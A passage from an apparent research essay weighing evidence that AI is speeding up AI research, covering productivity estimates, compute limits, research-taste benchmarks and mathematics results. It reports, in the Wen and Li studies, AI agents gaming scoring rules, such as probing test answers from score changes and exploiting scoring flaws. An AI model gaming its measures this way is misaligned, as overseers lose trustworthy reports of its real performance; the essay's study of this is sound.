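| Two-thirds | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |
| Four-fifths | 2.25-fold | 5.1-fold | 11-fold |

Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to roughly 10 because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. In November, Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. The similarity of the two figures is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence here for the reasons given earlier.

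Anthropic was more sceptical in April, when it estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research objected that about 5-fold would be enough if the gain applied to everything researchers do. The November figures fall between these two estimates.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, partly because engineering is only part of the labour.

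At OpenAI, the increase in coding may not be producing a matching increase in experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user Grendel1209 cites charts from the company's November report. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 regards this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and similar tools should bring a similar acceleration.

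A shortage of chips would explain the pattern well. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per person had reached a record in August, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. It expected compute to matter more as other bottlenecks eased. That month, new security rules cut the chips going to one type of training for its Astra models by 59% in a week, and similar work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had plenty of experiments waiting. If chips are the limit, agents can write more code without increasing the number of experiments, though a simple count would miss any improvement in the experiments' quality.

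### Why a doubling can't show compounding

Suppose METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that AI is the main reason. Every version of what happens next is consistent with that. According to dprkay, the recent trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies around 15 before October 2025. The later years in this table are invented for illustration:

| Gain in index points, year to October | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
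|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up fades | 15 | 29 | 20 | 16 |
| One-time speed-up | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| The pace keeps doubling | 15 | 29 | 58 | 116 |

METR has data only for the first two columns, where the rows are identical. Curvature in the past year's data could in principle distinguish the rows, but there are only a few models to plot, and the confidence interval is wide even for a straight line. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year depends on the last row. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

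Even the last row would not prove that acceleration was self-sustaining, because the acceleration might have come from Anthropic using more chips. Staff estimates, which give a rough check, rose from 4-fold in March to 12-fold in November, while the index probably gained about 18 points. That is around 6% per point, well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is needed for acceleration with fixed outside inputs. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, and Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch's, so this is only weak evidence that the current pace still relies on growing inputs.

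Better measurements are possible, and the companies could make most of them now. For example, they could publish algorithmic efficiency every quarter, which would exclude the effect of bigger training runs. A single fall in its doubling time would indicate a one-time speed-up.

To show whether AI itself caused any further fall, a company would also have to publish how much compute and staff time went into research. Anthropic's proposed metrics include how it allocates compute, which would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli. A more demanding test would give a few teams a fixed number of chips for a year and let them use each new model as it arrived. If their rate of useful results kept rising, better AI would be the most likely cause.

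Testing the perspiration argument also requires data on how researchers spend their time, which OpenAI began to cover in its November report. Repeating this survey every few months could show whether setting direction really takes a single-digit percentage of the work, and whether researchers use the hours they save to do more of it. The survey would be more useful if OpenAI also reported the share of experiments that lead to a change in a released model. If agents ran ten times as many experiments and that share fell by nine-tenths, the company would be no better off, because the same number of experiments would lead to changes.

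Outsiders will need a way to check the results. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Neither arrangement would help much if companies could remove the most informative numbers, as Anthropic did from METR's assessment.

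## Can AI choose research directions, and does the argument need it to?

Favaro and Clark raise an objection to their own argument. Even if a survey showed that researchers spend only 5% of their time setting directions, most of the progress might still depend on that 5%.

The objection applies even if people still make all the choices, because they would have to make far more of them. Suppose a researcher steers one project a week and 30% of the projects succeed. With automation the researcher can steer 20 a week, but soon uses up the best ideas, and the success rate drops to 6%. Successes would rise from 0.3 to 1.2 a week, a fourfold increase from 20 times as many projects. If the success rate dropped to 1.5%, automation would bring no gain.

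Defenders of the perspiration argument can reply that running many trials makes up for poor research taste, or that AI will learn taste too. Only the first reply lets the argument hold without AI having good taste. Evidence that AI is learning taste supports the stronger claim that AI can choose research directions well, rather than the perspiration argument.

### Can volume replace taste?

If one idea in 100 works and a company has compute for 1,000 trials, it will find about 10 good ideas. Tripling the compute would bring that to 30, and so would tripling the share of ideas that work. An AI whose ideas work a third as often as a good researcher's could therefore find as many good ones by running three times as many trials. But automating labour doesn't supply the chips needed for those extra trials.

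Taste is worth more than this if the tests make mistakes. Suppose every good idea passes its test, but so do 5% of the bad ones:

| | Trials | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Three times the compute | 3,000 | 30 | 149 | 17% |
| Three times the hit rate | 1,000 | 30 | 49 | 38% |

The company has to follow up each idea that passes, often with a larger and more expensive run. It finds 30 good ideas with either improvement, but has to follow up 179 ideas in one case and 79 in the other.

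Running more trials helps least with finding rare ideas. If one idea in 100,000 is as good as the Transformer, 1,000 trials have about a 1% chance of including one, and 3,000 trials have about a 3% chance. If the AI never proposes such ideas, extra trials won't help.

A large volume of work produced very good results in one Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The researchers chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model labelled examples, such as which of two chat replies was better, and a model about eight times its size learned from the labels. A method scored 0% if the larger model ended up no better than the small one, and 100%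 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 23%. In five more days, nine agents reached 97%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112, but the agents' time cost only about $22 an hour, or about $18,000 in total.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues also question whether research needs taste or just diversity. They have some grounds for this. The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so human taste would have ruled out some good ideas.

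However, people supplied much of the diversity. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers had. This fits premise 4 well, since people steered hundreds of hours of work with a short list of suggestions. It also supports the objection that a small share of the work can account for a large share of the result.

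The agents' methods did not always work on new tasks or at larger scale. The best one scored 94% on a new set of mathematics problems and 47% on code, but the second-best made code results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, they found no significant improvement. They tested only one method at that scale and think they may have set it up badly.

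People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents found ways to cheat it. For example, they could change their answer to one test question and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose or fell. The researchers, who had not predicted these tricks, disqualified the entries they caught and concluded that the main bottleneck was now designing measures that agents can improve on without gaming them. Deciding what to measure is part of setting a direction, so in this experiment trying many methods replaced taste in choosing them but made judgement about the goal more important.

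### Having ideas and judging them

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce ideas in bulk. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones.

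Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs first. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join those companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get their 25 interviews, so the interviews are a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole think. They also took place before most of the experiments described here.

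Experiments in 2026 give some support to the two people who worried about judging ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics chips to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

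The agents completed all of the engineering without help, including fixing broken chip set-ups and running hundreds of experiments, which is good evidence for premise 2. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their own collaborators beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

But the research was poor. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that what it had tried to build didn't exist. Most of the AI reviewers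 repeatedly judged the drafts inadequate, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way on one of the questions. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which probably encouraged the weak negative results.

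The experiment also left out the human steering that the perspiration argument relies on. A researcher who checked on the agent once a day might have told it to find better data and try again. These checks would have taken perhaps an hour in total, and nobody knows how much they would have improved the papers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked for new methods in a larger set of results. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as improving a small AI model or speeding up code for graphics chips, and allowed 2 to 12 hours per task. They took the best of each model's three attempts at each task, a total of 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify them. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Sixteen exploited flaws in the scoring. Li and colleagues checked by hand the solutions that Opus had labelled as novel approaches and confirmed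 only three.

Three in 252 is about 1%, but the study has no comparable figure for people. In the GPT-2 speed run, only one of the first 20 human records was an invention, so people who compete for a score also mostly reuse known techniques. The tasks rewarded the score, not novelty. The manual check could remove false claims of novelty but not find new methods that Opus had missed.

Li and colleagues also found that a simple rule could improve an agent's judgement. After every five saved changes, the software prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try something more radical. On one task the agent then rewrote its program in a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Some of what looks like poor research taste may be a habit that is easy to correct.

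In earlier work, an AI's research ideas had looked better than they turned out to be. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, though less feasible. After experts carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on human ideas. This test used models from 2024 or 2025, and the review found no later version of it.

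Newer models have overtaken all the models behind these results. Li and colleagues finished testing in July 2026, and the strongest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Neither study includes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

### Is taste a skill that AI can learn?

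Anthropic has compared Claude's judgement with that of its own researchers. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. These came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which the researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Claude models saw only the work up to each of those moments and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

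Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments where the researcher could have done better. To check that the judge didn't simply favour Claude, it also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions fell into one of these two groups, about 68% would have to be in the first group for the judge to prefer Mythos Preview half the time. Good researchers presumably go wrong less often than that, so the judge would prefer their decisions more often than Mythos Preview's.

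The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that AI is learning taste, though each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The judge only compared suggestions, and nobody tested whether the models' next steps would have worked.

A newer test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), does measure results. It defines experimental taste by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert with half the experimental compute has twice the taste. The test has eight open-ended tasks similar to research at leading AI companies. To separate taste from coding ability, the model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

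Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The leading models' advantage in compute had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can learn at least part of research taste. But when Sherburn measures the final score instead of compute, the acceleration disappears. The doubling time is 14.6 months, and the trend doesn't change. This may be because scores rise slowly near the end of a run. If an expert spends the second half of the budget raising a score from 0.60 to 0.62, a model that reaches 0.62 at the halfway point counts as having twice the taste, even though its result may be only slightly better. The saving in compute is real, but it may overstate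 how much the models' research has improved.

Opus 5.5 did much worse in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked agents what to do next, given only the information the laboratory had at the time. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each met about 40% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, though a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, ran each agent only once per task.

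The difference may come from feedback as well as subject matter. In *TasteVal* a model can run an experiment, learn from it and choose again, whereas in *LabBench* it must decide without seeing any results. Many routine AI experiments resemble *TasteVal* in this respect. Choosing the design for a very large training run is closer to *LabBench*, because the company may get only one attempt.

If taste is a skill, companies can try to train it. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes the likely method as reinforcement learning on the whole process from idea to code to experiment to result. The model would propose an idea, an agent would test it, and training would make the model more likely to propose ideas like those that worked. Automating routine work could help models learn to propose better ideas, because agents can run the tests and record the failures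 that researchers rarely publish.

Research taste is hard to train because results are sparse and arrive long after the idea. If training requires testing 100,000 ideas and each test takes one hour on one chip, the total is 100,000 chip-hours, which a large company could easily afford. At 1,000 chip-hours per test, the total is 100 million, or more than 11,000 chips running for a year. Companies would therefore train taste mostly on small experiments, and the model might learn to prefer ideas that work at small scale. There may be only a handful of past examples to learn from for the biggest decisions.

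AI reviewers could give faster feedback. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but one reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The others were stricter, but because both papers deserved rejection, the experiment doesn't show whether those reviewers can recognise good research.

### What do the mathematics results show about new ideas?

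Mathematics provides clearer evidence that AI can have new ideas, because a valid proof shows that an idea works. In his November essay, Patel describes AI producing hundreds of important results on problems that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to solve. In one case, an AI system took 88 hours to solve a problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Methods that people already knew how to apply had not been enough, so AI now supplies more than perspiration in mathematics.

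These results were a major reason Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

People had set the problems, though. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory matters more than settling many conjectures. AI companies mainly want to find methods that produce better models, and are happy to use one that works before anyone can explain why.

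That is a good argument for expecting AI to find new methods once it has a clear target, but a weaker one for expecting it to come up with the target itself. A famous conjecture is stated exactly, and generations of mathematicians have already decided that it is worth proving, whereas "make a better model" is a vague goal. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work of building advanced AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can improve without gaming them. This can go wrong, as it did when agents cheated in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

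Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as a model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it can solve. Patel also argues that big advances in AI tend to be general, so they show up on many measures at once. The Transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but their design also proved good at generating text and images.

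The Transformer example supports Patel's view that a narrow target can lead to a general advance. But someone still had to choose when to change targets. A company that only tried to reduce prediction error would have had little reason to develop reasoning models, which learn from rewards for correct answers. Patel's wider set of measures might have led it to develop them, but a company with several measures has to decide which to pursue when they conflict.

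Success on such measures also wouldn't convince everyone that full automation is close. In the debate that Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil expected that AI could beat any video game on the Steam store by 2027, but his median estimate for full automation was still 2040.

A historical test could show whether AI can choose problems and not just solve them. Patel suggests asking whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Similarly, researchers could train a model on text up to 2016, ask it which directions in AI deserved a large team, and compare its answers with what happened. Success would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret because the model would have far less text to learn from than today's models.

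### Does the argument need AI to choose directions?

A one-time speed-up doesn't require AI to choose problems or experiments. But if chips are scarce, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how well the experiments are chosen. With compute fixed and labour's weight at one-third, 20 times the labour raises research effort 2.7-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, but only 1.46-fold if it is 0.5. If AI also chose experiments well enough to get 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, those figures would rise to 4.7 and 3.3. Choosing experiments well therefore accounts for more of the gain when it is harder to substitute labour for compute.

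Letting AI choose experiments would also free more of people's time. Suppose a researcher's two hours a week of direction-setting consist of an hour and a half choosing experiments and half an hour choosing problems. If AI chose the experiments as well as doing the routine work, the limit on how much research one person could steer would rise from 20 times the current amount to 80 times. Premise 3 would then be easier to defend, but only because AI had acquired some of the taste that the perspiration argument is supposed not to need.

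People may have enough time to keep choosing the research problems themselves. A company makes few decisions as large as scaling up reinforcement learning for o1, and faster experiments would give it better evidence for each one. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* similarly argues for using AI to shorten researchers' feedback loops by writing code, running experiments and catching bugs. If the gains come from shorter feedback loops, a company could speed up its research a great deal even if its agents still failed tests like Kirgis and colleagues', where they work without people.

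Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to achieve with people choosing the problems, because each generation of models would still have to wait for their decisions.
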